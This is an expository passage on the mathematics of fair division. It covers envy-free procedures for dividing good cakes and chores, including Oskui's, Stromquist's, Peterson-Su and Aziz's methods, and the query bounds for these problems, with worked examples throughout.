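Trimming a piece of a good cake made it less attractive to the first cutter, so he didn't envy whoever got it, but trimming a piece of a bad cake makes it more attractive, so he may envy whoever gets it. Somebody also has to do the work that was trimmed off. Gus would stop envying Ivo if Ivo did all of it, but Ivo would then bear 12 and envy Hana, whose piece he counts as 8. Hana can't create the tie by enlarging X₁ either, because Gus's three pieces already contain all the work. Exemptions don't help, since with three people they add up to two cakes instead of one.

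### Oskui's procedure

Reza Oskui solved the problem by trimming both unpopular pieces and making sure the first cutter gets one of them. Robertson and Webb describe the procedure on pages 73 to 75 of their 1998 book. Descriptions usually split it into cases according to whose marks remove less, but a single rule in steps 3 and 4 covers them all.

1. Gus cuts the work into three pieces that cost him the same.
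2. Hana and Ivo each name the piece that costs them least, or several if they tie. If they can take different ones, they do, Gus takes the third, and they are done.
3. Otherwise both have named the same piece, X₁. On X₂ and on X₃, each of them marks how much to remove, starting from the same end, so that the rest costs as much as X₁. Each piece is cut at the mark that removes less.
4. Gus takes the trimmed piece that costs him less. The person whose mark set the cut on the other trimmed piece takes that one. The third person takes X₁.
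5. The person other than Gus who has a trimmed piece puts the two trimmings together and cuts them into three parts that cost her the same. The holder of X₁ chooses a part first, Gus second, and the person who cut gets the last part.

Because each cut follows the mark that removes less, neither Hana nor Ivo thinks a trimmed piece is better than X₁. The holder of X₁ therefore envies no one after step 4. The person who takes a trimmed piece cut at her own mark thinks it is exactly as bad as X₁, so she isn't envious either. Gus has the better of the two trimmed pieces in his view, and he finds both at least as good as X₁.

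The holder of X₁ chooses first among the trimmings, and the person who cut them considers the parts equal, so neither becomes envious in step 5. Gus chooses before the person who cut, so he doesn't envy her. That leaves Gus and the holder of X₁. Write c for Gus's cost measure and E₂ and E₃ for the two trimmings. Since X₁, X₂ and X₃ each cost him 1/3, the piece he took in step 4 costs him

1/3 − max(c(E₂), c(E₃)).

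In step 5 he takes the better of two remaining parts, so it costs him at most half of c(E₂) + c(E₃), which is at most the larger of c(E₂) and c(E₃). His total cost is therefore at most 1/3, and X₁ alone costs him 1/3.

This lead is smaller than Bob's on the good cake. Gus could do all of the larger trimming without envying the holder of X₁, but he might envy that person if he did both trimmings, so he must not choose last.

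In the example, Hana would remove half of X₂ and two thirds of X₃, and Ivo would remove a third of X₂ and half of X₃. Ivo would remove less from both pieces, so they are trimmed at his marks. For Gus, the trimmed X₂ has disutility 8 and the trimmed X₃ has disutility 6, so he takes the trimmed X₃. Ivo takes the trimmed X₂, which has disutility 8 for him, and Hana takes X₁, which has disutility 6 for her.

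Ivo counts the trimming from X₂ as 4 and the one from X₃ as 8, so he halves the second to get three parts of 4. Hana chooses the trimming from X₂, which she counts as 4, over a part she counts as 4.5. Gus takes half of the other trimming, a part he counts as 3, and Ivo takes the other half.

| | Gus's share | Hana's share | Ivo's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus's cost | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Hana's cost | 13.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
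| Ivo's cost | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Bouveret, Cechlárová and Lesca (2018), in *Chore division on a graph*, and Dehghani and colleagues report nine cuts for Oskui's procedure, compared with five for Selfridge-Conway. The steps above need at most six: two at the start, two to trim and two to divide the trimmings. Dividing each trimming separately would bring the total to eight. Combining the trimmings is safe because the proof for Gus depends only on how bad they are in total. Peterson and Su also combine trimmings in their procedure for four people.

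### Moving knives

Three people can divide a good cake without envy into connected pieces, using two cuts, if they can watch a moving knife and call out at the right moment. In Stromquist's procedure of 1980, a referee moves a sword across the cake from left to right. Each person holds a knife over the part to the right of the sword, at the point that halves that part by her own measure. At any moment, the sword and the middle of the three knives mark where the cake would be cut. A person calls "stop" when the left piece is worth as much to her as the better of the other two, and takes it. Of the other two people, the one whose knife is closer to the sword takes the middle piece, and the other takes the right piece.

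Neither of those two envies the caller, since they haven't called. They don't envy each other because a person whose knife is at or to the left of the cut thinks the middle piece holds at least half of the rest, and a person whose knife is at or to the right of it thinks the same of the right piece. Whichever of the three takes the left piece, the other two can share the middle and right pieces without envy. *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026) names this property robustness and builds a finite procedure on it. For three people, the procedure finds connected pieces with envy of at most ε, using a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε).

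On the two-flavoured cake, Ann calls first, when the sword is at 3/11 and Carol's knife, the middle one, is at 7/11. Ann gets the left piece, and she values it and the middle piece at 9/22 each. Carol gets the middle piece, worth 4/11 to her, and Bob gets the right piece, worth 6/11 to him.

In Ianovski's summary of the procedure, each person calls when she values the left piece at 1/3, which can be too early. Ann would then call at 2/9, with Carol's knife at 11/18, and would envy Carol because she values Carol's piece at 17/36.

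For a bad cake, the sword can start at the right end and move left. At first the piece to its left is the whole job, so nobody wants it. The first person who thinks this piece is no worse than the better of the other two calls "stop" and takes it. The person whose knife is closer to the sword now takes the right piece instead of the middle one. If Ann, Bob and Carol scrub the two-flavoured floor, Bob calls when the sword is at 5/9 and all three knives are at 7/9. Bob bears 1/3 of the job, Ann 1/9 and Carol 2/9, each by their own measure.

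Peterson and Su published a different method for chores that treats everyone alike.

1. The three people divide the work with any envy-free procedure for a good cake, as if they wanted it. Each portion gets the name of the person who would receive it, and she thinks it is the largest.
2. Ann and Bob split Ann's portion into two halves that both consider equal. Carol takes the half she prefers, and Bob takes the other.
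3. They treat Bob's and Carol's portions in the same way. The person who gave the portion its name always takes part in the split and gets neither half.

Step 2 uses a procedure by A. K. Austin. Ann holds two knives over the portion, one at the left edge and the other at her midpoint. She moves both to the right, keeping the part between them exactly half as bad, in her view, as the whole portion. When the right knife reaches the right edge, the left knife is where the right one began. If Bob first thought the part between the knives was more than half as bad as the whole, he now thinks it is less than half as bad, and vice versa, so at some moment in between he agrees that it is exactly half as bad.

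Ann ends up with half of Bob's portion and half of Carol's. By her measure, she has no more of Carol's portion than Bob does. Her piece of Bob's portion is at most half of it, while Bob's piece of her portion is exactly half, and she considers her portion the largest of the three. So she doesn't envy him, and the same argument works for every pair. The first division takes two cuts with Stromquist's knives, and each of the three splits takes at most two, so the total is at most eight. Peterson and Su acknowledge that other moving-knife schemes need fewer cuts, but value theirs for its symmetry.

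### What to check, and which errors bring envy back

Lester (2024), in *Cutting the Cake Into Crumbs*, used a computer to search for tastes that would leave somebody envious after the Selfridge-Conway procedure. The search took less than a minute and found none. Lester then planted errors in the procedure, and the program found an envious person within a fraction of a second each time.

One error was to let the trimmer leave the trimmed piece for the first cutter. In the good-cake example, suppose Ann had taken the piece from 5/9 to 7/9. Carol likes the other two equally, but if she takes the untrimmed one, Bob gets the trimmed piece, which is worth 1/9 to him instead of 1/3. Because Carol is indifferent, she could easily choose this way, so the rule has to require her to take the trimmed piece.

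Another error was to let the holder of the trimmed piece cut the trimmings. If Ann had done so in the example, Carol would have chosen first, and Bob has no lead over Carol. Bob would have valued Ann's three equal parts at 4/81, 4/81 and 10/81. Carol would have taken the last one because it is the longest, leaving Bob with 31/81 in total, while he would have valued her share at 37/81.

The order of choice in step 4 also matters. Ianovski's version lets the first cutter choose before the trimmer. If the third person has taken the trimmed piece, the first cutter values the two remaining pieces equally and may take the trimmer's other favourite, leaving the trimmer with the piece she likes least.

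The most likely mistake on the bad cake is to cut at the marks that remove more, which are Hana's in the cleaning example. Gus would then take what is left of X₃, Hana would take the rest of X₂, and Ivo would have to take X₁, a burden of 8 to him, although he thinks the other two pieces are burdens of only about 5.3 and 6. Hana and Ivo must also measure from the same end of each piece. If one trims from the left and the other from the right, the shorter trimming may still remove the part that the other person dislikes most, and the proof fails.

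| Stage | Selfridge-Conway, good cake | Oskui, bad cake |
|---|---|---|
| First cuts | The cutter would accept any of the three pieces | The same |
| Favourites | If the other two can take different favourites, they do, and everyone stops | The same, with the cheapest pieces |
| Trimming | The trimmed piece ties with the trimmer's second favourite | Both people mark from the same end, and the cut removes the smaller amount |
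| Choosing pieces | Third person, trimmer, first cutter; the trimmer takes the trimmed piece if it is there | The first cutter takes a trimmed piece, and the person who marked the other one takes it |
| Cutting the trimmings | The person, other than the first cutter, with an untrimmed piece | The person, other than the first cutter, with a trimmed piece |
| Choosing trimmings | Holder of the trimmed piece, first cutter, person who cut | Holder of X₁, first cutter, person who cut |

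Misjudging a cut or a mark does less harm than carrying out the steps in the wrong order. If Bob cuts the cake unevenly or Hana puts a mark in the wrong place, only the person who made the mistake can end up envious, because the proof that each other person is not envious uses only that person's own measure and the rules.

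## Envy-free procedures for any number of persons

Procedures for any number of people create domination between more and more pairs of people until some of the group can leave. Domination is the kind of lead that Bob has in the Selfridge-Conway procedure. These procedures allow a share to consist of several pieces, because no finite procedure finds connected envy-free shares for three or more people.

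### The common plan

Suppose n people have divided part of a good cake. Their shares are X₁, …, Xₙ, and R is the residue. Person i dominates person j if

vᵢ(Xᵢ) − vᵢ(Xⱼ) ≥ vᵢ(R).

The left side is i's lead over j, by i's measure. If the lead is at least as large as the residue, i wouldn't envy j even if j received the whole residue.

The people start with empty shares, so nobody is envious. If they divide some of the residue without envy and add the new pieces to their shares, there is still no envy, because values add up. Such a step also preserves every domination, since i's lead over j cannot fall and the residue cannot grow.

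The aim is to find a dominated group, meaning a group whose members are dominated by everyone outside it. The outsiders can then leave with what they have while the group divides the residue among its own members. However they divide it, no outsider will envy a member, because she wouldn't envy one who got the whole residue. The members won't envy the outsiders, because they already liked their own shares at least as much and now get more. At least one person leaves each time, so eventually one or two people remain, and two can finish with cut and choose.

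There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people, so a procedure that keeps adding new dominations and never loses one must find a dominated group after at most n(n − 1) additions.

### How the number of queries came down

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free procedure for any number of people in 1995. It always finishes, but the number of people sets no limit on the number of queries, because a lead can be arbitrarily small compared with the residue. Suppose Ann, one of four people, cuts the residue into four pieces of equal value to her, and after some trimming she and somebody else each hold a piece that she values at a full quarter. The new residue is worth at most half as much to her as the old one. If her lead over Bob is a millionth of her value for the residue, about 20 such steps turn it into domination. A lead of a trillionth takes about 40 steps, and depending on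 her tastes, the lead may be even smaller.

Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol*, gave the first limit on the number of steps that depends only on the number of people, n. The limit is a tower of six n's, n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))). For four people, a tower of only three fours is 4²⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Their procedure swaps pieces between people who are nearly indifferent between them, instead of shrinking the residue below every lead. Different swaps may need the same piece, so the procedure first produces a huge number of partial divisions to choose from.

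In 2017, Christian Bechler and Kenan Bitikofer gave a five-person counterexample to this procedure. According to *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026), it affects SubCore, the subroutine that does the trimming within the larger Core step, in versions of Aziz and Mackenzie's paper from before August 2017. Aziz and Mackenzie then changed SubCore and its treatment of ties. Psomas knows of no error in the revision, and Gabriel Iskandar, a student at Purdue University, has written an independent proof that it works. The 2016 result therefore stands, but anyone using the procedure needs the revised text.

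Georgy Sokolov reduced the bound to about n^(8n²) in 2023 by modifying the same procedure. In September 2026, Ye and Bai's *Cutting Down the Tower* reduced it to 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n. Their procedure first shrinks the residue until every lead is either tiny or huge compared with it. If Ann's lead over a piece is tiny, a little extra cake makes her willing to take that piece instead of her own. If it is huge, a moderate number of further steps turns it into domination. The procedure also discards partial divisions that would cause conflicts between swaps, so the number of partial divisions it needs is limited by a fixed power of n.

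The factor 2ⁿ came from the trimming. Psomas's own procedure, from October 2026, is slower because it tries every order of the people and every order of the pieces. He wanted a proof short enough to teach in one lecture. For three people, his general bound is about five billion queries, whereas the Selfridge-Conway procedure needs fewer than 15.

*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) replaces the trimming with payments in cake. Its procedure picks points of the cake at random, uses them to estimate how much compensation each person needs, and then checks every promised inequality exactly. If a check fails, it starts that step again. The result is therefore always envy-free, though the time the procedure takes depends on chance. For n people, it needs about n³⁰ queries on average, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever their tastes. *The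 Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduced this to n¹² log n, and Mackenzie and Suzuki have since reported about n⁵.

In November 2026, Aziz gave the first polynomial bound on the number of queries for a deterministic procedure. The proof checker Lean has verified the version with n⁷ log n queries, and a variant needs n⁶ log n. On 2 December, Ye (2026) showed in *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that, for a good cake, queries of the order of n³ are enough and no deterministic procedure can do better in general. The method permanently settles each of the n² comparisons between a person and a share, using about n queries per comparison on average.

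| Good cake, n people | Queries |
|---|---|
| Brams and Taylor, 1995 | finite, no limit |
| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | a tower of six n's |
| Sokolov, 2023 | about n^(8n²) |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | 2ⁿ times a power of n |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026 | about n³⁰ on average |
| Aziz, November 2026 | n⁶ log n |
| Ye, December 2026 | n³ |

### Aziz's procedure, step by step

Aziz's procedure is slower than Ye's, but it follows the common plan closely and comes with an example for three people, here named Jill, Kofi and Lena. They share a good cake divided into thirds. The table gives each person's density, which is constant within each third. Their total values for the cake differ, but this does not matter.

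| | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kofi | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lena | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The procedure repeats four steps.

1. Core: one person, the cutter, divides the residue into n pieces that she values equally. Everyone then gets the end part of a different piece, trimmed at the front where necessary, so that nobody is envious and at least one piece stays whole.
2. Test: if there is now a dominated group, everyone else leaves and the group carries on with the residue.
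3. Reassignment: otherwise the procedure looks for a lead of one person over another whom she does not yet dominate. It may swap some of the new pieces to create one.
4. Repair: the procedure removes any envy that the swap caused and hands out nearly all of the residue, in shares that everyone considers nearly equal. The lead from step 3 is now larger than what remains.

Jill first cuts the cake into the three thirds. Kofi and Lena both want P₃, so the trimming removes its first half. Jill gets P₁, Kofi gets P₂, and Lena gets the last half of P₃. Kofi values that half at 2, the same as his own piece, and Lena values it at 5/2. Nobody is envious. The residue is the first half of P₃, which is worth 1/2 to Jill, 2 to Kofi and 5/2 to Lena.

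The cutter gets exactly 1/n of what she cut, by her own measure. She gets at least that much because one of her n equal pieces stays whole and she envies nobody, and nobody's final share can be worth more than that to her. Her leads over the others therefore add up to her value for the residue, which is everything the trimming removed, so one or more of them must be at least 1/(n − 1) of that value. Jill leads Kofi by 0 and Lena by 1/2, and she values the residue at 1/2, so she dominates Lena.

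To test for a dominated group, the organiser can draw an arrow from each person to everyone she does not dominate. If the arrows lead from every person to every other, directly or through others, there is no dominated group. In the example, every arrow is present except the one from Jill to Lena, and Jill can still reach Lena through Kofi, so the procedure goes on to step 3.

Jill already dominates Lena, so her lead over Lena does not help further. Kofi does not yet dominate Jill, but he leads her by 1, half the value he gives the residue. This lead is large enough that no pieces have to move.

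In other cases a swap is necessary. Suppose that in a later round Jill values the three pieces at 1 each, while Kofi and Lena both value them at 1, 1 and 4. Jill and Kofi get the first two pieces whole, and Lena gets the last quarter of the third. Jill leads only Lena, whom she already dominates. Kofi and Lena value all three new pieces equally, so they can swap theirs without loss, which gives Jill a lead of 3/4 over Kofi. They keep their older pieces. If people are only nearly indifferent, a swap can cause a little envy, and the procedure chooses the swap so that the new lead is at least 4n² − 1 times this envy for n people, or 35 times for three.

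For the repair, Aziz puts n − 1 small buffers of residue in front of each bundle and a large share of residue behind it, then trims the bundles to remove the envy. Without the buffers, trimming could cut into old pieces and undo earlier dominations. Adding an equal share of the residue to every bundle would leave the envy in place.

Suppose a person values three bundles at 4, 5 and 4 and holds the third, so she envies the holder of the second by 1. Everyone values the residue at 72. Each bundle gains a large share worth 20 and two buffers worth 2 each, so she now values the bundles at 28, 29 and 28. Trimming half of one buffer from the second bundle removes her envy and returns only a piece worth 1 to the residue.

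Two buffers per bundle are enough for three people. If the trimming cut into an old bundle, there would be a gap between the heavily trimmed bundles and the lightly trimmed ones, because there are more possible depths of trimming than bundles. The people whose old bundles lie above the gap would strictly prefer the bundles above it to any below. But the trimming cuts a set of bundles only if someone whose own bundle is outside the set is indifferent between that bundle and one in the set, so it can't cut into an old bundle.

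In the example, the repair gives each bundle nearly a third of the residue by everyone's measure. The additions to any two bundles differ by at most 1/216 of the residue's value, and at most 1/72 of the residue remains. For Kofi this remainder is worth at most 1/36, and his lead of 1 over Jill has shrunk by at most 1/108, so he now dominates her. By the same reasoning, Lena dominates both Jill and Kofi. The next round starts with another Core step. Jill alone then meets the test for a dominated group, so she gets everything that is left.

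These three could have finished sooner by dividing the first half of P₃ into equal lengths, because their densities there are constant. But no finite number of queries can prove that a density is constant, so a procedure cannot rely on it.

Bundles sometimes change hands during a repair, but Aziz shows that when a dominated bundle does, the domination passes to its new holder. Each round that reaches the repair therefore adds at least one dominated pair, so at most n² such rounds can happen.

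### Trimming by medians

The pieces must be trimmed to prevent envy without wasting cake. Aziz allows a piece to be trimmed only if somebody values what is left of it exactly as much as her own piece, and a chain of such ties leads back to a whole piece. If everyone values every interval of the cake, only one set of cuts meets this requirement, and no other envy-free way of handing out end parts of the pieces leaves any piece larger.

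Finding the cuts is easy once it is clear who should get which piece. In the example, Jill should get P₁, Kofi P₂ and Lena P₃. The organiser keeps an upper limit, initially infinite, on the value each person can get. In each round, he trims every piece to the longest end part that nobody values above their own limit. Then he lowers each person's limit to their value for what is left of their assigned piece.

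| Round | Jill's limit | Kofi's limit | Lena's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5/2 |

In round 1 all the pieces are whole. In round 2, Kofi's limit of 2 allows only half of P₃, which lowers Lena's limit to 5/2. After that nothing changes, and these are the values in the right division.

Suppose the organiser had assigned P₂ to Lena and P₃ to Kofi. After round 1, Kofi's limit would be 4 and Lena's 2. After round 3, both would be 8/5, below what they should get, and both would keep falling. This happens in general. A correct assignment never lowers a limit below its true value, and any assignment brings every limit to its true value or below within n rounds.

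The organiser could therefore try every assignment and take the highest limits that result, but there are n! assignments, and each would need its own queries. Aziz saves queries by running all the assignments together and rounding each query point up to one of a few shared points, so that one table of answers serves every assignment. Rounding up only loosens a limit, so the right assignments still end at or above the true values. Some wrong assignments may now also end above the true values, so the highest limits are no longer reliable. But at least five-eighths of the assignments still end at or below the true values, so the median of all the limits for each person is at or below her true value.

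A further computation, which needs only a few queries, shows whether the medians are the true values. If they are not, it identifies a person whose median is too low. At least half of the assignments put her value at or below that median, so they must be wrong. The organiser discards them and starts again with the rest. This takes at most three runs for three people, who have six possible assignments, and at most 16 runs for eight people, who have 40,320.

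One run takes on the order of n⁴ queries, and the number of runs grows like n log n, so one trimming takes about n⁵ log n queries. With up to n² rounds, the total is n⁷ log n. The n⁶ log n variant lets the same cutter make several partial divisions in a row and swaps pieces across all of them at once. At least half of the people can then leave after one or two repairs, and the procedure needs only about n trimmings.

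### Any number of people and a bad cake

For a bad cake, person i dominates person j if i could do all the remaining work and still not envy j:

cᵢ(Xᵢ) + cᵢ(R) ≤ cᵢ(Xⱼ),

where c stands for cost. This reverses who may leave. With a good cake, the people who leave must dominate those who stay. With a bad cake, the people who stay must dominate those who leave, because those who stay will get more work and must not envy the others for having escaped it. Those who leave have no reason to complain, since the others' shares only get worse.

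Trimming causes more trouble with a bad cake, as in the cleaning example. In *N-person envy-free chore division*, Peterson and Su hold back some of the work as a reserve, so that people can add to a piece instead of trimming the others. Their procedure, which also uses domination, always finishes, but like Brams and Taylor's it has no limit on the number of steps that depends only on n. Dehghani and colleagues gave the first procedure with such a limit in 2018. They also introduced the search through all orders of people and pieces that Psomas later used for a good cake.

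Farhadi and Hajiaghayi brought the bound down to n! × 2^(25n+18) queries with a method they call deferred compensation. Their procedure makes many partial divisions and then exchanges pieces of work within them, so that people who end up with less work can take on some of the residue. An exchange may make somebody else envious, so the procedure works out the compensation before making the exchange. If a group of d people needs a certain exchange, the procedure takes d + 1 partial divisions in which that group is in the same position. It uses d of them to reduce the members' work by enough to cover any envy, and the exchange is then allowed in the last one. When the allowed exchanges link several groups in a cycle, the procedure merges those groups into one before any piece has moved. The bound is still impractical, at about 6 × 10²⁸ queries for three people.

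Aziz obtains n⁷ log n for a bad cake as well, by converting the trimming of bad pieces into a trimming of good ones, with people and pieces swapping roles. Ivo's least bad whole piece is a burden of 8 to him. He could take on half that burden by doing half of X₁, a third of X₂ or a quarter of X₃. In the converted problem, Ivo is a piece of good cake, and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are people who value half of that piece at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The median method can then trim the converted pieces, and the result can be converted back.

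For the cleaning example, this kind of trimming keeps X₁ whole and keeps two-thirds of each of the other pieces.

| | X₁ | 2/3 of X₂ | 2/3 of X₃ | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hana | 6 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Ivo | 8 | 8 | 32/3 | 28/3 |

Hana does X₁, Ivo does the part of X₂, and Gus does the part of X₃. Nobody is envious. Each trimmed piece is again tied with another piece, but now the tie is for the person who holds the trimmed piece. Ivo is indifferent between his piece and X₁, and Gus between his piece and Ivo's. Nobody dominates anybody yet. Hana comes closest, with a lead of 6 over Gus, but doing the residue would be a burden of 10 to her.

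The repair then adds about a third of the residue to each share, by everyone's measure, and leaves a small remainder. Hana still has leads of about 6 over Gus and 2 over Ivo. Once the remainder is smaller than either lead by her measure, she dominates both of them and can do the rest of the work alone without envying either.

### How many queries are unavoidable

Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that an envy-free procedure for dividing a good cake among n people needs at least on the order of n² queries if it doesn't use chance. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi extend this to procedures that use chance, and to a bad cake. When everyone's density is constant, a procedure that always succeeds needs at least n(n − 1)/2 queries on average, or 28 for eight people.

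The proof starts from a cake on which everyone has density 1, so that in every envy-free division each person gets a total length of exactly 1/n. Choose a random person and a random stretch slightly longer than 1/n. Within this stretch, raise her density sharply on a very narrow interval, and lower it very slightly over the whole stretch to keep the total the same. The change affects the answer to a query only if the query goes to her and one of its two endpoints lies in the stretch. The probability of this is about 1/n × 2/n = 2/n².

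If no query detects the change, the procedure assigns the same shares as before, and someone gets the bump. That person's share has length 1/n, shorter than the stretch, so the slight lowering removes less value from it than the bump adds. The chosen person's own share is worth no more to her than before, so she envies the person with the bump. If she gets the bump herself, she isn't envious, and the proof handles that case by changing two people's densities at once. A procedure therefore needs on the order of n² queries to detect the change with reasonable certainty.

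Ye raises the lower bound for a good cake to n³ for procedures that don't use chance. The hard cases have smooth densities arbitrarily close to constant, and the bound holds even if a share may consist of any number of intervals. Procedures that may use chance can also ignore it, so the answer for them lies between n² and n³.

### Cakes with good and bad parts

For three or more people and a cake with both good and bad parts, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that no number of queries is always enough. This holds even if the procedure uses chance or if everyone accepts some fixed degree of envy.

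Suppose the whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, and an opponent decides people's tastes as the queries come in. He always keeps a stretch at the right end that everyone likes and no query has touched. When Ann gets a query, he leaves her measure as it is and moves the start of the stretch to the right of the points in the query. For everyone else, he makes the part removed from the stretch bad and the rest of the stretch better, so that their totals are still 1. Nobody's earlier answers change.

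When the queries stop and the procedure announces its cuts, the opponent moves the start of the last stretch once more, past all the cuts, so one person gets the whole stretch. In the simplest case, everyone dislikes everything before it. The others then value that person's share at 1 or more, even if she also takes every bad part, and value their own shares at 0 or less, so they all envy her. If Ann likes one of the earlier parts, the opponent makes that part so bad for the others that there is still too much envy.

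An envy-free division of such a cake exists, but it has to split the last stretch, and no fixed number of queries is always enough to find that stretch. The argument assumes that the good and bad parts nearly cancel and can grow without limit, and that people cannot simply say which parts they like. If everyone can mark where liking turns into disliking, the group can cut the cake at all the marks and divide each part separately, using a procedure for a good cake if somebody likes the part and one for a bad cake if nobody does.

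### What remains impractical

The bound of n³ queries leaves out a constant factor. Where the constants are known, they are large. For eight people, one trimming by Aziz's method can take about nine million queries, while the halving method needs only 24 to give everyone a fair share. Mackenzie and Suzuki's bound for a single trial grows like n × s²⁴, where s is at least 2²², so s²⁴ is at least 10¹⁵⁸. A computer could answer the queries if people first wrote down their densities, but Aziz's method also has to keep track of all n! assignments, which is more than 10¹⁸ for twenty people.

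The cuts can be far too fine to make in practice. In Aziz's procedure for three people, a buffer may be worth 1/648 of the residue. For eight people, the tolerance can be as small as 256⁻⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the residue were a square kilometre of uniform land, a square buffer worth twice that tolerance would be about 20 nanometres wide.

Each person's share can also consist of very many pieces. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, points out that a procedure never makes more cuts than queries, so Ye's bound limits the number of cuts, but only to the order of n³. People who each want a single interval have to accept a little envy. Alexandros Hollender and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2025 that for four people the number of queries then needs to grow only like a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the envy they accept. *Nearly Settling the Complexity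 of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) extends this to five people and proves that for seven or more the number must grow like a power of 1/ε. The case of six is open.

People who share a good cake can avoid most of this by stopping early. If they run the Core step n times, with each person as the cutter once, nobody is envious and everyone has a fair share of the whole cake. Each person gets 1/n of the residue in the round when she is the cutter, and at least 1/n of what the group hands out in every earlier round, because she envies nobody. Each Core step makes at most 2(n − 1) cuts, so eight people need at most 112. They still have a residue to give away or throw out, and they can shrink it by repeating the rounds.

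Workers with a bad cake have to finish the job, but they can use the same idea to keep envy small. They repeat the Core step until everyone thinks only a few minutes of work remain, and then one of them does it. She may envy somebody, but by no more than those few minutes of work.

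## The competitive rule for a good cake

An envy-free division can still waste value. For example, after the Selfridge-Conway procedure on the two-flavoured cake, Bob and Carol could have made a trade that helped Bob without making Carol worse off.

People could trade after a procedure ends, but trades can bring envy back. If Bob and Carol trade, Ann may like one of their new shares better than her own. This can't happen with only two people, because each still has at least half the cake's value by their own measure.

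More queries don't solve the problem either, because finitely many queries reveal what certain intervals are worth to each person, but not how the value is spread inside them. Suppose a procedure gives one interval to Ann and another to Bob. In Ann's interval, almost all of her value may lie in the left half and almost all of Bob's in the right half. In Bob's interval, almost all of his value may lie in the left half and almost all of Ann's in the right half. Both would then gain by swapping right halves, but the answers to the queries would not reveal this. So no finite procedure that gives cake to two or more people can guarantee efficiency.

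The competitive rule gives a division that is both envy-free and efficient, but it needs to know everyone's density in full.

### Prices on a cake

Suppose everyone gets the same budget of play money, which is worthless once the division is over, and every part of the cake has a price. A division follows the competitive rule if, at some set of prices, everyone can buy the share she likes best and these shares fit together into the whole cake. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, state this with a price measure P, which gives each piece a price just as a person's measure gives it a value. They set three conditions:

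1. A piece has a positive price exactly when at least one person values it.
2. Everyone's share costs exactly 1, which is her whole budget.
3. Each person's share contains only parts of the cake that give her the most value per unit of price.

These conditions determine the prices once we know how much everyone gets. Let fᵢ be person i's density and uᵢ the value of her share to her. She spends 1 and gets uᵢ, and by condition 3 every part of her share gives her the same value per unit of price, so that ratio is uᵢ. On her share, the price density is therefore fᵢ(x)/uᵢ. Anywhere else she would get at most uᵢ per unit of price, so the price density there is at least fᵢ(x)/uᵢ. Since every valued point belongs to somebody,

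p(x) = max over all i of fᵢ(x)/uᵢ.

Each crumb goes to a person for whom it is the largest fraction of what she gets in total.

On the two-flavoured cake, suppose Ann takes the chocolate and Bob the vanilla, so each gets a value of 3/4. On the chocolate, Ann's density divided by her total is (3/2)/(3/4) = 2, and Bob's is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. On the vanilla the numbers are reversed. The larger ratio is 2 everywhere, so the price density is 2 and each half of the cake costs 1. At these prices, each person holds the half that gives them the most value for its price.

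If Carol joins them, the price density rises to 3 everywhere and each budget buys a third of the cake's length. Ann spends hers on chocolate and Bob his on vanilla, so each gets a value of 1/2. Carol takes a sixth of the cake in each flavour, for a total value of 1/3 to her. This division takes two cuts, at 1/3 and 2/3. The three would have reached the same values if Bob and Carol had made their trade after the Selfridge-Conway procedure.

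Economists used equal budgets to divide finite lists of goods before anyone applied them to cakes. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, traces the idea to 1959, when Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied pari-mutuel betting, in which the odds depend on how the bettors spread their money. If the bettors have equal stakes, the result is a competitive division with equal budgets.

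### Why nobody is envious and nothing is wasted

By condition 3, a person gets at most uᵢ per unit of price from any piece Z, so

vᵢ(Z) ≤ uᵢ × P(Z).

The division is envy-free because another person's share costs 1, so it is worth at most uᵢ to person i, and her own share is worth exactly uᵢ.

To show that the competitive division is efficient, we compare it with any other division Y₁, …, Yₙ. By the inequality, vᵢ(Yᵢ)/uᵢ is at most P(Yᵢ) for each person i. The sum of these ratios is therefore at most the price of the whole cake, which is n because n people each spent 1. If the new division helped someone and hurt nobody, every ratio would be at least 1 and at least one would be more than 1, so the sum would be more than n, which is a contradiction.

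Condition 3 is stricter than the requirement Dietrich Weller used when he brought the rule to cakes in 1985, which was only that nobody could afford a better piece. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that Weller's requirement can waste value. In their example, Pia values the first of three slices at 30 and the others at nothing, while Raj values the second at 10 and the third at 20. The prices are 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Pia buys the first two slices and Raj buys the third. Pia already has everything she values. If Raj sold a fraction x of his slice, he would lose 20x and could buy only enough of the second slice to gain 12.5x. So neither can afford a better piece, yet Pia holds a slice that only Raj values. Condition 3 rules this out because Pia gets 150 per unit of price from the first slice and nothing from the second.

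Under an intermediate definition, people who are indifferent between pieces must buy the cheapest. That restores efficiency, but it can allow two divisions with different values. If Pia values the second slice at 1, she can end up with 31 and Raj with 20, or each can end up with 30. Condition 3 allows only the division in which each has 30.

### Weller's theorem

Weller proved that if everyone has an additive, atomless measure, a good cake always has an envy-free and efficient division, and that prices and equal budgets can produce one. His definition of efficiency required only that no other division be better for everyone, but the theorem also holds for the stricter definition used here.

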